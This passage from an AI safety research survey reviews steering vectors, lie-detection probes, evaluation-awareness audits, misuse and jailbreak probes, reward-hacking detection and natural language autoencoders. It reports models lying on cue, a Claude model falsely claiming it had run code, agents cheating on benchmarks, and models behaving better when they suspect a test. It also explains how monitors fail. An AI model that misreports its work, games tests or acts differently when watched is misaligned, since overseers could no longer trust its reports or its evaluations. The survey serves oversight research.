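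Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mamba and BTLM to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. Linear probes trained only on Alice's prompts could still predict the correct answer on Bob's. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions had an AUROC above 0.7 on Bob's hard ones. These models seem to represent the correct answer while giving Bob's wrong one, but they may be playing a character rather than lying.

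A later study of Mamba and other state-space models uses "steering" in another sense. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by 2 or 5, without adding a vector for any concept. This improved benchmark results by an average of 8.27% across seven models. In the Mamba model they studied most closely, they selected 668 of 768 components, so the method strengthens most of a layer rather than one particular property. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether these models represent concepts as directions.

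### Mixtures of experts, diffusion and written reasoning

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. The experts add their outputs to an ordinary residual stream, so researchers can train probes in the usual way. Kaiser and Enderby did this with one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, when they checked models' denials of sentience. Steering could be less predictable, because changing an activation slightly might make the router choose different experts. Kaiser and Enderby didn't test this, since they only read the activations.

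Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps. Researchers have often found directions in diffusion models that generate images and applied them throughout these steps, according to *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026). The work on image models doesn't establish how well steering works in diffusion models that write text.

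Models that reason in writing are still transformers, but they produce much more text before they answer. The evidence on them is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues got some models to mention a hint more often in their reasoning, but the effect depended heavily on the model and the questions.

### Translating a vector with a linear map

To carry a vector from a source model to a target model, researchers usually run both on the same texts. Let hᵢ be the source model's activation on text i, and gᵢ the target model's. They then use least squares to find a matrix W that turns one into the other as accurately as possible:

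W = the matrix that minimises Σᵢ ‖gᵢ − Whᵢ‖²

If v is a steering vector in the source model, Wv is the translated vector for the target model. W doesn't have to be square, so the two models can have activations of different lengths.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested whether steering vectors translated from one model work in another. They used 11 concepts with two Llama models and one Qwen model, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The translated vectors steered about as well as the target models' own. Huang and colleagues report that the translated vectors did better in 31 of 42 cases. Measured by the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, the translated vectors did better in only 19 of 42, mostly by less than a percentage point.

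The close match is weaker evidence than it seems, because in this test Huang and colleagues fitted W on the same contrast pairs that they used to make the steering vectors. Suppose W fits those texts perfectly, so that Wh = g for each of them. The translated mean-difference vector is then

Wv = W · average(h⁺ − h⁻) = average(g⁺ − g⁻)

which is exactly the target model's own mean-difference vector. A perfect fit is normally possible when there are fewer texts than entries in the source activations, even if the source model doesn't represent the concept in any useful way.

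A harder test is to fit W on texts about a different concept. The table shows the share of harmful answers when Huang and colleagues steered models towards harmfulness. For each target model, the share is an average over the two source models.

| Target model | No steering | Its own vector | Translated, W fitted on harmfulness texts | Translated, W fitted on texts for another concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
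| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 96% | 96% | 65% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 88% | 89% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 100% | 97% | 51% |

The translated vectors still had a large effect, but much of the apparent match had come from fitting W on the concept's own texts. For fear, two of the six vectors translated without those texts made the model express slightly less fear than it did without steering. Results for the multiple-choice concepts mostly held up better, perhaps because those datasets all share a format that ends with an answer letter.

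Translating a steering vector from one model to another matters. Huang and colleagues added a Llama 2 vector to Llama 3.1 without translating it, which was possible because the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. The probability of the corrigible answer fell from 82% to 48%, while Llama 3.1's own vector raised it to 90%.

They also translated a harmfulness vector from a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to the one with 7 billion. Steering with this vector made the larger model give harmful answers in 86% or 88% of cases (the paper gives both figures), compared with at most 54% for the small model. A small model may therefore be able to supply a vector that works better in a larger one. But they again fitted W on texts about the concept, so much of the translated vector's effect may come from the larger model's activations.

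#### A map fitted on vocabularies

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* by fitting W without running the models on any text. A model has an output vector for each token and chooses the next token by comparing these vectors with its final activation. The researchers fitted W on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens and then used it to translate steering vectors.

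Vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters usually affected the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way as its own vectors did. Vectors for reducing toxic text also transferred between sizes of GPT-2. A map based on output vectors works even on vectors from middle layers. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because whatever is added to the residual stream can persist until the last layer.

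The steering tests were only between models of the same family, which share a vocabulary. The method may not always work even within a family, because the token vectors of different sizes of Gemma 2 were much less alike.

#### A map fitted on general text

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors between model families. They started from Gemma 2 2B, for which researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder and labelled its features. If those features could be translated into other models, nobody would need to repeat the expensive labelling.

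Puri and colleagues fitted their maps on 500,000 general texts. Besides least squares, they tried an orthogonal map, which is limited to rotations and reflections. They then made vectors for ten topics, such as gardening and video games, both in Gemma's feature space and in Llama 3.1 8B itself. Their score is

100 × (share of texts on the topic with steering − share without) / (1 − share without)

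at the best steering strength. If steering raises the share from 10% to 55%, the score is 50.

| Layer of Llama | Llama's own vector | Orthogonal map | Least squares | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

Llama's own vectors did better than the mapped ones at four of the five layers, and by 5.6 points on average. Still, the orthogonal map preserved most of the effect between two model families without using any text chosen for the concepts.

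Least squares did little better than random vectors, although it had worked in the two earlier studies. In a related test of finding the right feature in Llama, it scored 0.85 out of 1 when fitted on 10,000 texts but only 0.03 when fitted on 500,000. More data normally helps a regression, so the failure may come from how this fit was set up, and it doesn't show that least squares is unsuitable in general.

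Puri and colleagues also applied the orthogonal map to a version of Llama trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. They measured how well a translated feature identified the texts that activated the original one, but did not steer this version. At layer 19, the AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary chat version, and the drop was similarly small at other layers.

### Rift and lie detection across model families

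Reliably labelled lies are difficult to collect, so a validity classifier that worked in new models without retraining would be especially useful. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested for this kind of transfer using three small models from different families: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and SmolLM2 1.7B.

Instead of fitting a map, Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the same model's activations on 48 neutral prompts. For an activation h and prompt activations a₁ to a₄₈, the description is

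r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, a₄₈))

This gives 48 numbers for every model, however long its activations are. If one model's activations were a rotated copy of another's, the angles would be the same and the descriptions would match exactly.

Nyoma told the models to lie about 24 simple facts in a role play, trained a logistic-regression probe on the descriptions from one model, and tested it on another. Across the six combinations, the AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.933. When the probe also had to detect lies prompted differently, through a bluffing game, the average fell to 0.821.

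The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have been detecting length. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer to and from Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC dropped from 0.96 to near 0.

The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the control itself may have caused the failure. Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved. So there is good evidence of transfer for only one pair of model families, and only for lies told on instruction. The probe might also be responding to the instruction to pretend. Even after a successful transfer, researchers would have to set the probe's threshold again in the new model.

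#### A measure of deception that uses no direction

Nyoma also repeated a different recipe separately in each model. It starts from a matrix that contains the activations of every token at one layer. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how strongly the activations extend along successive directions. The residual rank is

1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

This measure is high when the eight strongest directions leave out much of the activations. In two Qwen models and Phi-3-mini, it was higher for the lie than for the honest answer to the same question in all 92 pairs. Nyoma interprets this as a sign of conflict between what the model represents as true and what it writes.

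Length is a problem here too, because residual rank tends to rise with the number of tokens. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts in the smallest Qwen model, the ratio of the average residual rank for lies to that for honest answers fell from 1.49 to 1.33, but the lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs. The padding was the repeated word "Note:", which adds tokens but little variety, so the role-play instructions may still have raised the residual rank because they contain more varied text.

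#### A direction that detects lies but doesn't cause them

Nyoma then tried to make the smallest Qwen model lie by steering it with the average difference between its activations for lies and honest answers. Steering removed the correct word from the model's answers to all eight test questions, which at first looked like lying, but the answers were incoherent, such as "Harmony" where the correct answer was Mercury. When Nyoma required a specific, plausible false answer, steering succeeded on none of the eight questions. Subtracting the vector from lying runs did not restore any correct answers.

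### Transfer between languages

A vector made from text in one language may also work when the same model writes in another. Testing this doesn't require a map between activation spaces, because all the activations come from a single model.

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested steering for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages. These concepts are hard to transfer because figures of speech, idioms in particular, differ between languages. Across 408 combinations of model, concept and language pair, steering raised the share of texts with the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. The share rose by a statistically significant amount in 233 combinations and fell by a significant amount in six.

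The language the model was writing in made a large difference. In Qwen3 8B, vectors made from Bengali text raised the share in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, but vectors from other languages lowered the share in Bengali by 0.6 points. A direct instruction raised the Bengali share to 20.8%, so the model was able to write figurative Bengali.

Liu and colleagues compared the target language's own vector with the average of the vectors from the other languages to find out what the vectors had in common. The average steered at least as well. When they removed the component along this average from the language's own vector, the remainder steered less well. The useful part of each vector therefore seems to be largely shared between languages.

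In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) made sentiment vectors from lists of positive and negative words. They counted a text as a success only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. With vectors from English words alone, Gemma 3 4B succeeded 95.0% of the time in English, 54.6% in Hausa and 25.6% in Sundanese. Combining words from 11 languages raised the rates for Hausa and Sundanese to 58.9% and 27.2%. Qwen and Llama models of similar size had much lower success rates, at 2.1% and 9.6% in Hausa even with the combined vector.

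The length of the vectors may be part of the problem. In Gemma, activations for Javanese text had a length of about 2,000, while the combined steering vector's was about 5,000. At high coefficients, steering could make the text incoherent, especially with the English vector. Laurent and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the coefficient for each language. The same direction may transfer between languages even if each needs a different steering strength.

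Nyoma trained a lie-detection probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B's English answers about capital cities and tested it on answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.0 in every language, even when the honest and lying prompts were the same length. This test was better controlled than the tests of transfer between model families, but the facts were very simple and the model had again been told to lie.

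### Transfer between text and images

Some models generate both text and images, one token at a time, with the same weights. Zeng and colleagues used three of them to test whether a vector made from text could change images, and whether one made from images could change text. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 matching pairs of edited images. They divided the effect of each transferred vector by the effect of a vector made from the same kind of data as the output. A ratio of 1 means the two vectors worked equally well.

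The average ratio was 1.04 from text to images and 0.68 from images to text. Transfer into images looks better partly because the image vectors used for comparison were weak in two of the three models. The ratio also varied by concept. It was 0.95 in both directions for emotion, while for size it was 1.12 into images and 0.32 into text. The vector for left and right hardly transferred.

Even vectors for concepts specific to text or images had related effects in the other medium. A vector for formal language made the model draw people in more formal clothes, and one for low image resolution made it write shorter, less certain descriptions.

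In one model, the average activation for happy images was more than ten times closer to the average for sad images than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the sad-to-happy vectors computed from text and from images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. Both can be true because subtracting the sad average from the happy one removes whatever all the images share, and does the same for sentences.

However, vectors could transfer without pointing in similar directions. In Emu3.5, the largest of the three models, the text and image vectors were almost at right angles for every concept except colour, but many still transferred. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work that found good transfer only from text to images. That work mainly studied a model with separate weights for the two media, so sharing weights may help transfer.

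### From small open models to frontier models

In the four studies of transfer between models, researchers transferred steering vectors and probes only between models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Researchers have also applied the same methods within much larger models. Cooney and colleagues tested models with up to 1 trillion parameters and found that lies on prompted trivia questions were easier to detect in more capable models. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes depended less on the wording of the follow-up question in larger models. Post-training may weaken this trend, because probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies less well in chat models than in base models.

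Translating a vector into a frontier model with a map fitted on texts requires that model's activations, which usually only its developer can record. Anyone with that access can also derive a vector directly from the model, and in Atlas-Alignment the target model's own vectors mostly worked better. Translating a probe would be most valuable when researchers have no labelled lies from the target model and so can't train a probe on it directly. For example, they could train a probe on a small model organism with a known hidden goal and translate it into a frontier model whose goals are unknown. Huang, Lee, Puri, Nyoma and their colleagues did not test this. It would require the two models to represent their own concealed goals in similar ways, which is a much stronger assumption than that they represent gardening or happiness similarly.

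## Use in audits and monitoring of released models

Developers use activations from their own models in two main ways. Before release, they check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises the safety tests. After release, they use probes to watch for misuse. Most of the evidence comes from what developers publish about their own models. Outsiders without access to the activations can't repeat this work, but they can try the same methods on open models and test how the commercial models behave.

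### Steering against "this is a test"

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being evaluated.

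A model may also detect a test without mentioning it in its output. Researchers therefore look for a direction in the model's activations that separates tests from ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues used 16 contrast pairs, with phrases such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". To check a safety test, researchers run it normally, then run it again while steering away from the "test" end of the direction. If harmful behaviour becomes more common, the good result may have depended on the model detecting the test. The steering vector is used to check the evaluation, so the released model doesn't need it.

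Audits of this kind also need random vectors as a control. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of normal runs and 6% of runs with the vector. If random vectors of the same length raise the rate to 5%, only one of the four extra percentage points is specific to the test direction. If the rate doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the vector may have failed to suppress the awareness.

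Anthropic has used this method in several audits. In 2025, it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with suppressed evaluation awareness in longer simulated conversations and in honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave).

In Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other tests. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. Or it might recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use.

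Only the second explanation predicts that the test direction will also be active when real users attempt misuse, and that suppressing it there will make the model more compliant. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to test. He also notes that steering reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested but had much less effect on awareness it didn't express. The experiment may therefore have underestimated how much the model's behaviour depends on that awareness.

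Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and studied the effect of suppressing it. In Claude Opus 4.7, suppression increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding when it released the model, according to allthings.how. A developer has little reason to exaggerate such an unfavourable result, which makes it more credible than a reassuring one. But outsiders can't check whether the vector affected only evaluation awareness.

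### The same method on open models

Anyone can add experimental controls when testing an open model. Heidari and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every model, the direction at the best layer separated ordinary conversations from questions in the MASK honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. A random direction did not explain this separation.

However, the direction hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to write that it was being tested. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models, the best random direction reached a higher correlation than this one did. This may be partly because at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness.

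Steering towards the "test" end raised the models' mentions of tests by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Steering the other way didn't consistently reduce these mentions, which were already close to zero. Some steering strengths made Qwen3 32B return empty answers. An automated audit could easily count an empty answer as harmless, so the steered model's fluency matters here too.

#### Tests or test-like formatting

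A direction that seems to represent whether a model is being tested may instead represent the format of tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to distinguish evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts that varied format and purpose separately, the best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance, because its answers depended mostly on format.

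Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness and its effects across the models. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant, so a model that is good at recognising tests doesn't necessarily change its behaviour much in response, and may not be easy to steer. In small Gemma 3 models, steering along the test direction affected three tasks, while steering with random vectors did not.

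Their behavioural results also suggest that models can behave well for reasons other than thinking they are being watched. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Both statements may make a model more careful. If so, suppressing a test direction could remove some general caution as well as the belief that the situation is a test.

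#### Two kinds of evaluation awareness

In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) found that Qwen3 32B's compliance with harmful requests varied with the kind of test its reasoning mentioned. They gave the model each of 55 harmful requests 500 times and read its written reasoning. It complied with 57% of requests when the reasoning mentioned a possible test of its abilities, such as following complex instructions, and with 25% when the reasoning mentioned a possible test of whether it would refuse.

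They then steered the model with a vector for evaluation awareness. The table shows what kind of test the model mentioned, as a percentage of the responses in which it mentioned one:

| Steering | Ability only | Safety only | Both | Unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from awareness | 18.7% | 37.7% | 1.7% | 41.9% |
| None | 28.9% | 43.9% | 8.7% | 18.5% |
| Towards awareness | 57.0% | 19.4% | 19.3% | 4.3% |

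The vector changed which kinds of evaluation awareness appeared, as well as how much. Two audits could therefore each report halving evaluation awareness but have suppressed different kinds, with different effects on refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri caution that steering also changes which responses mention a test, so the table doesn't show that steering changed the model's interpretation within any one response. They also inserted sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning, but their paper is inconsistent about whether those sentences raised or lowered compliance.

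Zhuang and Aranguri cite a 2026 replication by Read and colleagues in which unrelated vectors could suppress evaluation awareness as effectively as vectors made for that purpose. This is a serious problem for audits that use steering, so these audits need both random vectors and vectors for rival concepts as controls.

Changing the prompt can work better than steering. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, took 200 prompts that six small models strongly recognised as tests. Steering made the models classify 27% of them as ordinary use, removing test-like wording did so for 48%, and combining the two did so for about 71%. Steering worked better in the larger models, reaching 41% in Phi-3 Medium. The experiment measured how the models classified the prompts, not whether their behaviour changed.

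### Probes that monitor models in use

Probes add little computation because they use activations the model has already computed. Scoring one activation of 8,192 numbers takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations. Running a separate monitoring model with 100 billion parameters takes about 200 billion operations per token, over ten million times as many.

Google has used this kind of work to deploy probes that detect misuse of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues found that their cyberattack probes needed both new ways of combining token scores and varied training data to handle long conversations and deliberate attempts to evade the safeguards. If a probe is uncertain about 5% of conversations and sends only those to a language model, running that model costs a twentieth as much as having it check every conversation.

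Cunningham and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The system combines linear probes with separate classifiers to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A first stage that uses little computation checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The full system used 40 times less computation than a single classifier that reads every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

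Misuse probes are the strongest examples of probes in practical use, but their task is easier than a validity classifier's. A request for help with a cyberattack is usually visible in the text, so people can label examples and check whether the probe's alarms are correct. The success of misuse probes is therefore little evidence that a probe could reliably detect when a model falsely denies having a hidden goal.

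#### Reward hacking

A model reward hacks when it scores highly on a task without doing what the task was meant to require, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three common agent benchmarks. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

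Researchers computed a mean-difference direction from simple, artificial examples of code. To find out what the direction represented, they searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image model that cheated by hiding information in its output. The direction therefore represented something broader than the style of the code examples.

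The direction might still represent the topic of cheating rather than the model's knowledge that it is cheating. Both passages describe cheating by someone or something else, so a probe along this direction could also flag an agent that is honestly discussing a flaw in a test. The Apollo deception probe had a similar problem with honest confessions.

Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models reading the agents' reasoning, and that the probes performed well outside their training data. Both claims depend on what counts as reward hacking. Goodfire's examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so some of what the probes detect may be evaluation awareness. A larger share of alarms will also be correct in these runs than in settings where cheating is rare.

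#### Hidden steering in a released model

Developers can also steer a model while customers use it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it would limit the model's help with developing frontier AI models in a narrow set of cases, without telling users when this happened. The methods included steering vectors and changes to the user's prompt. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to jc-aiwiki.

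Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours after strong objections, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 also notes the revision. Users whose requests trigger the safeguard now see that a less capable model, Opus 4.8, has taken over. Hidden steering would have been a particular problem for outside researchers, who could have measured the model's ability at AI research without knowing that Anthropic was reducing it.

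### Natural language autoencoders

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so it can reveal things auditors hadn't thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to Claude models.

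An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained is 1 − L/V, where V is the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If V is 0.5 and L is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the paper explained 60% to 80%.

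This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both models on text summaries, then added a penalty during later training that kept the descriptions readable. The descriptions still contain invented details. For example, an NLA given a text about a royal dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be right, so the researchers look for repeated themes.

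#### Checking the descriptions in Claude Opus 4.6

During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.

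The faulty training data is the strongest evidence in this case, because it doesn't depend on reading activations. In other cases, the researchers checked the descriptions with steering or with attribution graphs, which trace how parts of a model contribute to its output.

An edited description can also supply a steering vector. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "grab it", the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse and reconstructed an activation from each version. They then steered with the difference:

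Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, but it shows the description had captured something the model used.

Such checks cannot settle whether a model believes it is being tested, because nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether the readings changed as expected. Signs of evaluation awareness were more common in tests than in real use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A summary on monkfrom.earth reports these signs in 26% of problems from SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. A tool that only detected the format of benchmarks could produce a similar difference.

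NLAs also helped automated investigators audit a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a flaw. Investigators with an NLA found the flaw's cause more often than those without one. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that developers could lose these benefits if they trained models to produce harmless-looking readings.

#### From Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2

By September 2026, Anthropic was using NLAs in its audits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a Claude model acting as an investigator, which used an NLA to read suspicious transcripts and looked for differences between the audited model's activations and its text. Anthropic had particular reason to check more than the text, because Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

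In one transcript, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. The model had no tool for running code, so the transcript alone proves that the claim was false. The NLA's description of the model's activations when it made the claim included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which is evidence that the model also represented the claim as false. Providing such evidence is close to what a validity classifier is meant to do.

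In another example, a long simulated conversation with a dependent user, the model behaved well, and the NLA accurately described the text as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". This example is harder to interpret because a model can represent a text as resembling test data without concluding that it is being tested, or acting on that conclusion.

Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found indicated significant misalignment. The examples can't show how common the patterns are, because the investigator mostly read transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged. All the activations came from an early version of the model, so the released version may differ.

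Anthropic published rates of evaluation awareness for Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means the readings link the awareness to a specific choice by the model. Awareness with no visible effect scores between 2 and 5, so the share of transcripts with any awareness could be much higher than 43%.

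cheema objects that these figures don't show how the awareness changed behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse. Steering could help to answer this, but only Anthropic can steer the model.

Outsiders can still change the prompt. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Fable 5.2, the general-use version of the same model, on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

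This experiment is direct evidence that what Fable 5.2 is told about a test can change its behaviour a lot, and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. But the experiment covers one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well, whether or not the model already suspected a test. Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary coding benchmark, so its low cheating rate on obvious traps may not extend to less obvious ones.
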